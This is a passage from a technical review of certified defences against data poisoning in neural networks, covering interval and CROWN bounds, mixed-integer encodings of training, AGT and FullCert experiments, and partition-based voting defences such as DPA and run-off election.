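$$W_t = \frac{(1 + 2\alpha)^t - 1}{b}$$

Using batches of 10 instead of 100 makes every width ten times larger, because one altered label then has ten times the weight in the average. A lower learning rate makes the widths grow more slowly but also slows learning. Halving the rate and training for 40 steps instead of 20 gives a width of 0.443, slightly larger than before.

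Sosnin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to predict household electricity use, with up to 100 altered inputs per batch. Larger batches tightened the bounds on the error. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also loosened the bounds more quickly.

The networks in that experiment also had looser bounds when they were wider or deeper. A formula for interval products shows why. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, a method close to AGT, write each range as a centre $m$ and a radius $r$. The product of two ranges $A$ and $B$ then has

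$$m_C = m_A m_B, \qquad r_C = (|m_A| + r_A)\,r_B + r_A\,|m_B|$$

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to $1 \pm 0.1$. Half of its weights are $0.5 \pm 0.01$ and the other half are $-0.5 \pm 0.01$. Each product has a radius of $0.51 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.061$. When the neuron adds up the products, the centres cancel but the radii add, which gives $0 \pm 6.1$. To reach 6.1, every input with a positive weight would have to be high while every input with a negative weight was low. That may be impossible, since all the inputs depend on the same earlier weights, but interval arithmetic ignores this dependence. The next layer then starts from ranges of this size. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

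Cross-entropy with many classes also loosens the bounds. Suppose a network has ten classes and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each class's probability then lies between 0.015 and 0.451, and this range is exact for any one class. But the ten upper limits add up to about 4.5, while real probabilities must add up to 1. AGT bounds the gradient for each class separately, so its box includes impossible updates in which all ten probabilities are high at once. With two classes, the network needs only one score, so this problem disappears. Certifying a prediction is also harder with ten classes, because the predicted class has to beat nine others in the worst case.

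Because of these effects, meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, according to Sosnin and colleagues. They trained their handwritten-digit model for only three steps, each on all 60,000 training images. In several other runs, they cut the learning rate sharply as training went on, which limits how much later steps can widen the bounds.

### Linear bounds in place of ranges

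A range for a neuron's value contains no information about which inputs and weights produced that value. CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 for networks with known weights, keeps some of that information. It bounds each output by a linear function of the previous layer's values, then rewrites this function in terms of earlier and earlier layers until it depends only on the network's input. This lets terms cancel before the algorithm substitutes any ranges.

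The ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's value before the ReLU, $\hat{z}$, lies between −1 and 3, the value after it is at most $0.75(\hat{z} + 1)$ and at least $\hat{z}$. To bound the network's output from above, CROWN uses the upper line where the neuron's outgoing weight is positive and the lower line where that weight is negative.

During AGT's training run, a weight's range may include both signs, and then it is unclear which line to use. Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN by letting the coefficients of the linear functions be ranges as well. Their upper bound for output $j$ of a network with $m$ layers is

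$$\gamma_j^U = \max\Big\{\mathbf{\Lambda}^{(0)}_{j}\,\mathbf{x} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{\Lambda}^{(k)}_{j}\big(\mathbf{b}^{(k)} + \Delta^{(k)}_{j}\big)\Big\}$$

where bold letters stand for ranges. $\mathbf{\Lambda}^{(k)}$ holds the coefficients carried back to layer $k$, $\mathbf{b}^{(k)}$ holds the biases, $\Delta^{(k)}$ holds the offsets of the lines around the ReLUs, and the maximum is the upper end of the resulting range.

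CROWN's advantage over IBP is well established for known weights, but with uncertain weights its bounds can be tighter or looser than IBP's. For an example where they are tighter, suppose two hidden neurons compute $w_1 x$ and $w_2 x$, and the output is their difference. Let $x$ lie in $[1, 2]$ and both weights in $[0.9, 1.1]$. IBP gives each neuron the range $[0.9, 2.2]$ and the output the range $[-1.3, 1.3]$. CROWN first collects the terms into $(w_1 - w_2)x$, whose coefficient lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$, giving the exact output range $[-0.4, 0.4]$.

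Now suppose one hidden neuron subtracts two inputs that both equal 1, and the output multiplies the result by a weight $v$ in $[-1, 1]$. Ignoring the ReLU, IBP computes 0 for the neuron and therefore 0 for the output. CROWN starts from the output, computes the coefficients $v$ and $-v$, treats them as independent and gets $[-2, 2]$. The bounds differ because the product of interval matrices, unlike that of ordinary matrices, can depend on which pair is multiplied first.

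Sosnin and colleagues compared CROWN and IBP on the electricity data by the average width of the final parameter ranges. CROWN gave tighter bounds for deeper networks, and IBP was sometimes better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they ran both and kept the tighter limit for each quantity, which is valid because the true value lies within both sets of bounds.

CROWN could in principle bound the backward pass too, since it works for any chain of functions with linear upper and lower bounds. But linear bounds on the softmax, which appears in the gradient of the loss, can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. The researchers got their tightest results by using CROWN or IBP for the forward pass and interval arithmetic for the backward pass.

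### Writing the training run as an optimisation problem

Even with better forward bounds, AGT still reduces the set of possible parameters to a box after each step. Sosnin and colleagues instead write the whole training run as a system of equations and inequalities, and use a solver to find the smallest and largest final value of each parameter. This is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), meaning that some unknowns must be whole numbers and the constraints may multiply two unknowns together.

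The encoding begins with the attacker. Each training example $i$ gets a binary variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker alters that example and 0 otherwise. For yes-or-no labels, the constraints are

$$x^{(i)} - \epsilon s_i \le \tilde{x}^{(i)} \le x^{(i)} + \epsilon s_i$$

$$y^{(i)}(1 - s_i) \le \tilde{y}^{(i)} \le y^{(i)}(1 - s_i) + s_i, \qquad \tilde{y}^{(i)} \in \{0, 1\}$$

$$\sum_{i} s_i \le n$$

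If $s_i = 0$, the example keeps its original input and label. If $s_i = 1$, its input may move by up to $\epsilon$ and its label may take either value. The set of altered examples is fixed for the entire run. The interval version of AGT gives the attacker more freedom, since it allows $n$ new points in every batch and a different worst set of points for each parameter.

In the forward pass, the constraints for a layer multiply unknown weights by unknown values from the previous layer. Each ReLU needs a binary variable $a$ to record whether the neuron is active. If $L$ and $U$ are known limits on the neuron's value $\hat{z}$ before the ReLU, with $L < 0 < U$, the constraints are

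$$\hat{z} \le z \le \hat{z} - L(1 - a), \qquad 0 \le z \le U a, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $a = 1$, the first pair forces $z = \hat{z}$. With $a = 0$, the second pair forces $z = 0$. This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constants that switch constraints off. The constants are computed with interval arithmetic. If they are larger than necessary, the encoding is still correct, but the problem is harder to solve.

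The loss must have a gradient that such constraints can express. Squared error works because its gradient, $2(\hat{y} - y)$, is linear. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\hat{y})$ for labels of −1 and 1, also works. It has the same shape as a ReLU and needs one more binary variable per example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no exact encoding of this kind.

The backward pass reuses the variable $a$ as the slope of the ReLU. The rest of the pass consists of products of two unknowns, such as a weight and a derivative. The forward and backward passes at a given step share the same weight variables, so each weight must have the same value in both, whereas intervals allow the two values to differ.

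Finally, the program contains one copy of all the parameters for each training step, and the ordinary gradient descent update links each copy to the next.

Every solution to this system is a training run that some permitted dataset would produce. The solver obtains a box by minimising and maximising each entry of $\theta^{(T)}$, so it solves two optimisation problems per parameter.

Size is the main obstacle. The number of ReLU variables is the number of neurons times the number of examples per batch times the number of training steps. A network with 50 hidden neurons, trained for 200 steps on batches of 10,000, would need about 100 million of them. Solving such programs is NP-hard in general, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially.

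### Cheaper versions of the program

A relaxation drops or loosens some constraints to make the problem easier. The solver then searches a larger set that still includes every real training run, so the bounds remain valid.

One relaxation lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. An attacker with a budget of one point could then alter two points by half, and a neuron could be partly active. Another relaxation replaces each product $c = ab$ with linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes. If $a$ lies in $[a_L, a_U]$ and $b$ in $[b_L, b_U]$, then $(a - a_L)(b - b_L)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives the first of four inequalities:

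$$c \ge a_L b + a b_L - a_L b_L, \qquad c \ge a_U b + a b_U - a_U b_U$$

$$c \le a_L b + a b_U - a_L b_U, \qquad c \le a_U b + a b_L - a_U b_L$$

For $a$ and $b$ in $[0, 1]$, the inequalities allow the product of 0.5 and 0.5 to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If both ranges are 0.1 wide, the error is at most 0.0025 in either direction. The envelopes are therefore tight only when the ranges are already narrow.

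Relaxing both the products and the binary variables gives a linear program (LP), which is solvable in polynomial time. Relaxing only the products gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and relaxing only the binary variables gives a quadratic program (QP). Relaxing the products makes the program larger, because it adds separate variables for each weight, example and step.

A *rolling horizon* cuts the run into shorter windows. The solver computes a box for the parameters after, say, five steps, and the next window starts from that box. The program tracks all dependencies between steps within a window but loses them at the boundary. Since each window is a separate problem, the solver can also pick different altered points each time. The researchers also suggest splitting the program by training example, so that many small problems could be solved in parallel, but they have not tested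 this.

### What tightening achieved on 128 points

Sosnin and colleagues compared all these methods on the toy dataset of 128 points for which they had also retrained the model after every possible label flip. The points form two interlocking half-moons, one per class. The model was a linear classifier with ten parameters on polynomial features of the two coordinates, trained for 14 steps with a hinge loss. The attacker could flip one label. Each table entry gives the total width of the ten parameter ranges, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

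| Steps per window | IBP | LP | QP | MILP | MIQCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2.2) | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | – | 275.4 (59.7) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (85.5) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | – | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (whole run) | – | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

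The MIQCP for the whole run gave the exact box. For every limit on every parameter, some label flip produced a model that reached it. The total width of the IBP box was 22 times as large, so about 95% of it was excess.

Most of that excess remained unless the solver kept the binary variables. The full LP was 39% narrower than IBP. Restoring the exact products reduced the total only from 207.7 to 201.9, whereas restoring the binary variables instead reduced it to 16.6. This ranking may not hold for deeper networks. A model with a single linear layer has no hidden ReLUs and far fewer products of unknowns, so the McCormick envelopes had less opportunity to loosen the bounds.

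Surprisingly, the largest MIQCP was also much faster to solve than the ones with windows of three to seven steps. The paper doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that the full run starts from known parameters. Once the choice of which label to flip, if any, is fixed, so is the rest of the run, so there are only 129 possible runs. A later window starts from a box of infinitely many points, which leaves far more to search. The limit of one hour per problem may also explain why windows of seven steps gave looser bounds than windows of five.

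For this dataset, retraining 129 times is a simpler way to find the answer, so the experiment served as a check on the method.

The exact box still left a small gap when the researchers used it to certify predictions. They compared the regions of the plane where the box proves a prediction safe with the decision boundaries of all the retrained models, and found that some points just outside those regions were also safe. The gap remains because even an exact box contains combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces.

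Limits on combinations of parameters can remove some of these impossible models. In the earlier example with outcomes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the constraint $w_1 + w_2 \le 1$ excludes the point $(1, 1)$. The same MIQCP can compute such limits, but each one requires solving another problem.

### FullCert and MIBP-Cert

Lorenz and colleagues developed FullCert at the same time as AGT, using largely the same interval methods. PyTorch, the standard deep learning library, computes gradients only for ordinary numbers, so they wrote BoundFlow, a library for training with ranges. They demonstrated FullCert on two datasets.

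The attacker in FullCert may shift every feature of every training input by up to $\epsilon$ and every feature of the test input by up to $\epsilon'$, but cannot change labels. This threat model fits an attacker who adds faint noise to every image in a collection.

In AGT's terms, this is bounded change with $n$ equal to the size of the dataset and $\nu = 0$, together with a backdoor trigger at test time. Sosnin and colleagues are therefore right to call it a special case, but they did not compare the two methods' bounds on the same task. FullCert's softmax bounds already avoided the flaw in AGT's 2024 formula.

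The same group followed FullCert with MIBP-Cert, a method based on mixed-integer programming that they first called BiCert. According to Sosnin and colleagues, MIBP-Cert encodes the forward pass and the gradients with exact products, as their own MIQCP does, but solves a separate problem for each training step and again assumes that the attacker may alter every example. The nearest equivalent in the half-moons experiment is the MIQCP with one step per window. Its total width is 198.5, compared with 339.7 for IBP, but that is still 13 times the width of the full program. On that small task, at least, tracking dependencies across steps tightened the bounds more than bounding each step precisely.

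### Exact certification

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues' February 2026 paper removes the remaining gap by including the test in the program as well. Each test example gets a binary variable for the model's prediction, and the solver maximises the number of errors directly. The program does not enclose the final parameters in a box, so it excludes impossible combinations of them. The attacker also has to choose a single dataset for the whole test set.

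The solver uses branch and bound, which repeatedly fixes some binary variables, relaxes the others and discards branches that cannot beat the best attack found so far. At any moment, the damage done by that attack is a lower limit on the worst-case damage, and the solver also has an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two limits are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

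Sosnin and colleagues added several techniques to speed this up. One searches for better attacks by swapping a few altered labels for clean ones and retraining many models at once on a graphics processor. For up to about four flips, the search can try every combination, which is enough to prove that an attack is optimal. Another technique tightens the big-M constants. Tightening them for each test example would require solving two hard optimisation problems every time, so they solve just two in total, for a single stand-in input that covers the whole test set. In a trial with eight replaced points, tighter constants lowered the upper bound faster but hardly helped to find attacks, while the search found strong attacks quickly.

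All the models had a single linear layer:

| Dataset | Task | Features | Training points | Test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Tell two flower species apart | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| Diabetes | Predict disease progression | 10 | 320 | 89 |
| Half-moons | Separate two curved classes | 9, computed from 2 | 100 | 40 |

On the diabetes data, the attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 and aimed to maximise the total loss over the training run. The optimal attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling. On the half-moons data, the optimal attack with five flipped labels bent the decision boundary far out of place and caused many errors.

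Five flips was also the most for which the solver could prove optimality. There are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five of 100 labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six, so the solver handled more flips than trying every combination would, but not many more. The researchers attribute the limit to the relaxations inside the solver, which become weaker as the budget grows. Their claim to have the first sound and complete method applies only to ordinary training of finite networks, since earlier certificates based on the neural tangent kernel are exact only for infinitely wide ones.

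In every setting that the 2026 paper tested, the incomplete methods, including AGT with intervals, certified 0% of test predictions. The researchers attribute this to the small datasets, where one altered point makes up a large share of every batch. The comparison therefore doesn't show how AGT would perform on the large batches it needs. The two approaches currently work on different problems. Interval AGT has produced useful bounds with batches of thousands of examples, while exact certification has worked for linear models trained on at most a few hundred points.

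## What has been certified against poisoning so far?

Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on four tasks: predicting household electricity use, recognising handwritten digits, detecting disease in retinal scans and predicting the steering angle of a car. They used the fast interval version throughout and published their code. The 2024 and 2025 papers present the same four experiments, so they provide one set of evidence. The certificates are informative on some of these tasks, but the training runs were short, and two of them updated only the last layers of a network.

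### How AGT bounds each attacker's objective

AGT bounds each of the three attack objectives for one example at a time over the parameter box and then averages the results.

An untargeted attacker aims to stop training from converging, so the objective is the average loss, usually over examples from the training set. AGT computes a lower limit on the squared error as well as an upper one, and no permitted dataset can give an error below it. The lower limit is 0 if the label lies inside the output range, and otherwise the squared distance from the label to the nearer end of the range. In the two-weight example, where the upper limit was 0.328, the lower limit is 0.016. With cross-entropy, the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so a probability between 0.622 and 0.881 gives a loss between 0.127 and 0.475.

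For a targeted attack, AGT works out which classes could still receive the highest score:

$$\hat{S} = \big\{\, i : \hat{y}_i^U > \hat{y}_j^L \;\text{ for all } j \ne i \,\big\}$$

The example counts as 0 if every class in $\hat{S}$ is safe, and as 1 otherwise. When the true label is the only safe output, the certified accuracy is one minus the average of these values.

For a backdoor attack, the certificate must cover a range of test inputs as well as a range of parameters. In the earlier example, the two-weight network's output at $x = 1$ was at least 0.428 after the update, enough for a "yes" at a threshold of 0.4. If a trigger can shift $x$ by 0.05, the output is still at least 0.406 and the certificate holds. If the trigger can shift $x$ by 0.1, the lower limit drops to 0.385 and the certificate fails, although the parameter box is the same. A backdoor certificate can therefore fail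 because the model is sensitive to changes in its input, even when the training data had little influence.

### Household electricity use

The electricity data consist of about 2.05 million readings with 11 features each. The main model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, or about 650 parameters, trained in one pass through the data with batches of 10,000. Sosnin and colleagues varied how many points per batch the attacker could alter and how far the attacker could move the inputs and labels. Raising any of these limits loosened the bounds on the test error.

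At the largest budget, $n = 10{,}000$, the attacker may alter every point in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues call the resulting bounds non-vacuous, meaning that they still give some information. This is possible because the attacker can change each point only slightly. It is harder to judge how much information the bounds give, because both papers present them as curves and there is no natural level of squared error at which a model counts as broken. A useful comparison would be the error of always predicting the average consumption. A bound below that error would prove that the model had learned something useful from any permitted dataset.

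For smaller budgets, the strength of the guarantee depends on how the altered points are spread across batches, because $n$ applies to each batch. With $n = 100$, the certificate covers an attacker who alters 100 points in each of about 205 batches, or about 20,000 in total. But an attacker who knows the data order could put all the altered points into one batch, so the guarantee for the whole dataset covers only 100 altered points out of 2.05 million.

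Sosnin and colleagues suggest a statistical guarantee for cases where poisoned points are spread evenly at random. If 0.5% of the electricity data is poisoned, about 10,000 points, a batch contains 50 of them on average, and the chance that any batch contains more than 100 is less than one in a million. The certificate for $n = 100$ would then cover 100 times as many poisoned points, with a tiny chance of failure.

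The per-batch budget also makes it harder to tell why larger batches tighten the bounds. The researchers compared batch sizes from 100 to 10,000 with $n$ fixed at 100, so the attacker controlled every point in the smallest batches and 1% of the largest. They attribute the tighter bounds to this dilution. But a full pass takes about 20,500 steps with batches of 100 and 205 with batches of 10,000, so larger batches also give the excess far fewer steps to grow, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

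To compare the bounds with real damage, the researchers attacked the electricity model. In one test, they altered 2,000 randomly chosen points per batch, each by up to $\epsilon = 0.02$, to push particular parameters in a chosen direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean run, while the computed bounds also included values farther from it.

In another test, they tried to stop the model from learning one particular example by replacing some points in each batch with randomly labelled copies of its input. They also tried to make the model learn the example faster by adding correctly labelled copies. The error on that example stayed within the certified limits in every run, and none of the attacks pushed it close to those limits. These were simple attacks, so a stronger one might do more damage.

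### Handwritten digits with flipped labels

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. In this experiment, the attacker could change labels but not images. Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. This step doesn't use the labels, so the attacker can't influence it and the certificate remains valid.

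This step reduced a linear classifier with ten outputs from 7,850 parameters, with the pixels as input, to 330, with the 32 components as input. The reduction helps because interval bounds are loose when there are ten classes. Every batch here is the whole dataset, so the budget per batch is also the budget for the whole dataset.

Certified accuracy fell as the number of flipped labels grew. AGT gave stronger guarantees than randomised smoothing, an earlier method for linear models, only when few labels were flipped. Its guarantees were weaker than those of a large ensemble of models in every setting tested.

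### Fine-tuning on suspect retinal scans

The retinal experiment resembles the situation of a hospital adding a new disease to a working model without fully trusting the new scans. The dataset contains 97,477 scans in four classes, one normal and three abnormal, and the model only has to tell normal from abnormal. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a small network, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons, on every class except the rarest, drusen (deposits under the retina). They then fine-tuned only the dense part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them drusen scans that an attacker might have altered.

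The first stage used a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. An altered image passes through the convolutional layers before it reaches the part still being trained. If the convolutional layers amplified small changes, the ranges would already be wide by that point.

The accuracy of the model before fine-tuning is a natural yardstick. As long as the certified accuracy after fine-tuning is higher, using the suspect scans provably gives better accuracy on the test set than ignoring them, whatever the attacker did within the limits. The certificates reached this level at different budgets:

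- **Images only.** Certified accuracy fell below the yardstick when the attacker could alter about 500 scans per batch by more than $\epsilon = 0.02$, or about 5 of the 255 grey levels in a typical image.
- **Labels only.** It took at least 600 wrong labels per batch for certified accuracy to fall to the yardstick.
- **Images and labels without limit.** The attacker could replace scans with anything at all, and the certificates were weaker.

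Flipped labels did relatively less harm here than in the researchers' two-dimensional test, probably because this network is deeper.

Six hundred labels are 10% of the batch and 20% of its drusen scans. According to an appendix to the 2024 paper, however, drusen scans make up only 30% of each batch, which would make 600 labels a third of them. The whole drusen collection contains 7,754 scans, so if the attacker can choose which batch the altered scans go into, the guarantee for 600 labels covers about 8% of the collection.

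The researchers also ran an attack by labelling randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed within the certified bounds. Mislabelled scans are therefore a real danger for this model, and the low certified accuracy at large budgets isn't only due to loose bounds.

**The clipping level.** If an attacker can insert any data at all, a single point could have an enormous gradient, and no finite bound would hold. AGT therefore requires element-wise clipping for substitution: training forces every entry of each point's gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. For a batch of $b$ points, the upper limit on each entry of the average gradient is then

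$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{sum of the } b - n \text{ largest upper limits} \;+\; n\kappa\Big)$$

This assumes that the attacker removes the $n$ points with the smallest gradients and replaces them with points that contribute the maximum, $\kappa$. With 600 replacements in a batch of 6,000, the inserted points can add up to 0.05 to the average if $\kappa = 0.5$, but only 0.01 if $\kappa = 0.1$. A lower clipping level therefore limits the attacker more, but it also clips the gradients of clean points, so the model learns more slowly.

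Both papers describe this trade-off in reverse, reporting that raising $\kappa$ in the retinal experiment increased certified accuracy and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy. A higher $\kappa$ can help certification indirectly, because a model that learns more may separate the classes by a wider margin, but its ordinary accuracy should then rise too. This is probably a slip, with "increasing" written in place of "decreasing".

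In the backdoor test, the attacker could alter images by the same amount $\epsilon$ during training and at test time. Certified backdoor accuracy is the share of test scans that the model provably classifies correctly whatever permitted trigger they contain. Even without any poisoning, this accuracy fell below 50% when the test scans could change by $\epsilon = 0.009$, which is about two grey levels per pixel and too small to notice.

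Sosnin and colleagues take this to mean that the model is highly vulnerable to altered inputs. That may be true, but a low certified accuracy doesn't prove it, because the bounds on the test input may be loose. They also point out that a more precise method for the final pass could give stronger guarantees. This would not require retraining, since the parameter box stays the same.

The experiment covered only faint changes spread over the whole image. Many backdoor triggers are small but conspicuous, like the traffic cone that makes a lane detection system fail. Such a trigger changes a few pixels by far more than the limit of 0.009. The backdoor objective allows any set of triggers, so AGT could in principle cover a visible patch, but the experiment did not test how well that would work.

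### Steering angles

The fourth experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Its convolutional layers come in four sizes, with 24 to 64 filters, and are followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos from a public self-driving dataset, then fine-tuned the dense layers on a sixth, which has difficult lighting. The attacker could shift the recorded steering angles of some frames by up to $\nu$ but could not change the images. Such shifts could come from a faulty sensor or a tampered driving log.

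Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. The certified limit on that error rose with the number of altered labels, and rose much faster when $\nu$ was larger. The researchers also drew the range of possible steering angles on individual frames, for an attacker who could shift 300 labels per batch by up to 0.01. This attack is very mild, because it moves the average label in a batch of 10,000 frames by at most 0.0003, whereas 600 flipped labels in the retinal experiment could move the average by 0.1.

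The mean squared error is also a poor measure of safety for a car, because the average can be low even when the prediction for one frame is dangerous. The range of predicted angles that AGT computes for each frame is more useful. A developer could define a safe range for each frame and count the frames where the prediction provably stays inside it. This would give a bound on unsafe predictions, as in the targeted objective.

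### How much training the certificates cover

Sosnin and colleagues say their framework gives guarantees "without modifying the model or learning algorithm". For bounded changes, this is accurate in that the update rule is ordinary gradient descent, but substitution requires clipping. In all cases, they also chose settings that keep the bounds from growing too wide, and the number of gradient steps shows how restrictive those settings were.

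The settings in the table come from the appendix of the 2024 paper. The number of steps is the number of training examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. The learning rate shrinks during these runs as $\alpha_t = \alpha / (1 + \eta t)$, where $\eta$ sets how fast it falls. The last column is the sum of the learning rates over all steps divided by the starting rate, which gives the number of steps at the starting rate that would have the same total.

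| Task | Training examples | Batch size | Passes | Gradient steps | Equivalent steps at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | 205 | 19 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Steering angles | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 |

The figures for the two fine-tuning runs are approximate because they use the size of the whole dataset, as given in the appendix. If a pass covers only the new drusen scans, the retinal run had about 5 steps instead of 32. The last column assumes that $t$ counts steps, not passes. The decay listed for the electricity run suggests this, since that run has a single pass and a decay applied per pass would have no effect.

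The shrinking learning rate makes the bounds much tighter. In the one-parameter example of how the excess grows, each step multiplies the width of the range by $1 + 2\alpha$. Over 205 steps at a constant rate of 0.02, an early error would grow about 3,100-fold. With the decay from the table, it would only double. The 2025 paper lists no decay for the electricity experiment, so it is unclear whether the published curves used it.

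By contrast, training a digit classifier for ten passes with batches of 100, a common setup, takes 6,000 steps. Three steps can still produce a usable linear classifier, especially with the high starting learning rate of 5.0 used here. Neither paper compares the accuracy of these short runs with that of a longer run without certificates. That comparison would show how much accuracy a developer gives up to get a certificate.

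The short runs are less of a drawback for fine-tuning, because developers often adapt an existing model by briefly training only its last layers, much as in the retinal and steering experiments. Those certificates treat the earlier layers as fixed, so they do not cover poisoned data in the first stage of training. Within that limit, the retinal result is the most useful of the four, because a developer can use it to estimate how many bad labels a batch of new data may contain before training on it could make the model worse.

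## How do other certified defences work, and which gives the stronger guarantee?

AGT leaves training almost unchanged and calculates how much an attacker could change the resulting model. Most other certified defences redesign the training so that a few altered examples can have only a limited effect. When Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with a vote among thousands of small models, the vote gave stronger guarantees at every attack budget but took hours, while AGT took seconds.

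### Voting among models trained on separate data

The defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ separate groups, trains one model on each group, and returns the class with the most votes.

A hash function, a fixed formula that turns an example into a number, determines which group the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. The group must depend only on the example, because if it depended on the example's position in the file, one inserted example could move all the later ones into different groups and affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random seeds.

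Adding or removing one training example then changes one group, and so at most one vote. The worst possible change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Let $v_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and suppose that the class with the lower number wins a tie. The prediction cannot change if the number of insertions and deletions is at most

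$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{v_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(v_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 1,000 models classify a handwritten digit. The digit 7 gets 530 votes, 1 gets 310, and the other digits share the remaining 160. A tie would go to 1, so the certificate covers $\lfloor (530 - 311)/2 \rfloor = 109$ insertions or deletions. If 109 votes move from 7 to 1, 7 still leads by 421 to 419. One more would produce a tie at 420, and 1 would win.

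Replacing an example counts as two changes in DPA, because the old example leaves one group and the new one may join another, so the same vote covers only 54 substitutions. AGT's budget $n$ counts a replaced point once, which matters when comparing the two methods.

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a strong guarantee needs many models, which leaves less training data for each. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and German traffic signs (43 classes). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

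| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

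On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each right only half the time reach 93% accuracy when they vote, because their mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits. Since the individual models can be poor, voting doesn't always need thousands of times more data than a single classifier, though Sosnin and colleagues object that it may. Their objection is stronger on the harder datasets, where splitting the data further made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse.

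DPA also ignores any limit on how much an attacker may change each example. It treats a group as compromised whether the attacker brightened one pixel or replaced the whole image. If an attacker makes faint edits to many images, DPA's guarantee can therefore be much weaker than necessary.

If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version, SS-DPA, therefore trains every model on all the images but gives each model labels only for its own group. It assigns images to groups by their position in a sorted list, so a flipped label affects only one group. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was right 89% of the time, and certified accuracy stayed at 50% or more for up to 392 flipped labels. With 3,000 models on MNIST, it stayed at 50% or more for up to 645.

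On the easier task of telling ones from sevens, a specialised version certified 95.5% of test images against flips to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels. Ones and sevens probably form two clusters even without labels, so a model needs very few labels to learn which cluster is which digit.

Partitioning methods such as DPA offer some protection against backdoor attacks, although Sosnin and colleagues state that, unlike AGT, they cannot reason about such attacks. A DPA certificate holds for whatever input the model receives, including one that already contains a trigger. It proves that the vote on that input would have been the same without the poisoned data. The trigger could still affect the vote, because it might fool even a cleanly trained ensemble. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered on the assumption that the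 trigger fails without poisoned training data. AGT's backdoor certificate doesn't need this assumption because it covers every permitted trigger.

### Getting more from the same votes

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, strengthened the certificate by using each example in several models. Suppose DPA trains 1,000 models, and they vote 600 to 400 between two classes. Ignoring ties, the certificate covers 100 insertions or deletions. Finite aggregation might instead train 10,000 models on overlapping data, with each example used in ten of them, so each model is still trained on as many examples as before. If the vote is 6,000 to 4,000 and every altered example could switch ten votes from the winner to the other class, the certificate would again cover 100 changes.

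But the defender knows which ten models share an example, and some of them may already vote for the other class. If no such set of ten contains more than eight votes for the winner, each altered example narrows the gap by at most 16 instead of 20, and the certificate covers 125 changes, though the defence needs ten times as many models in this case.

Run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the models but changes how they vote. The two classes with the most votes go into a second round, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose the first round gives 40 votes to A, 35 to B and 25 to C. If every model that voted for C scores A above B, A's lead grows from 5 votes to 30. The gain in robustness is smaller than the wider lead suggests, because the certificate must also cover attacks on the first round, such as pushing A out of the top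 two or replacing B with a class that would do better against A.

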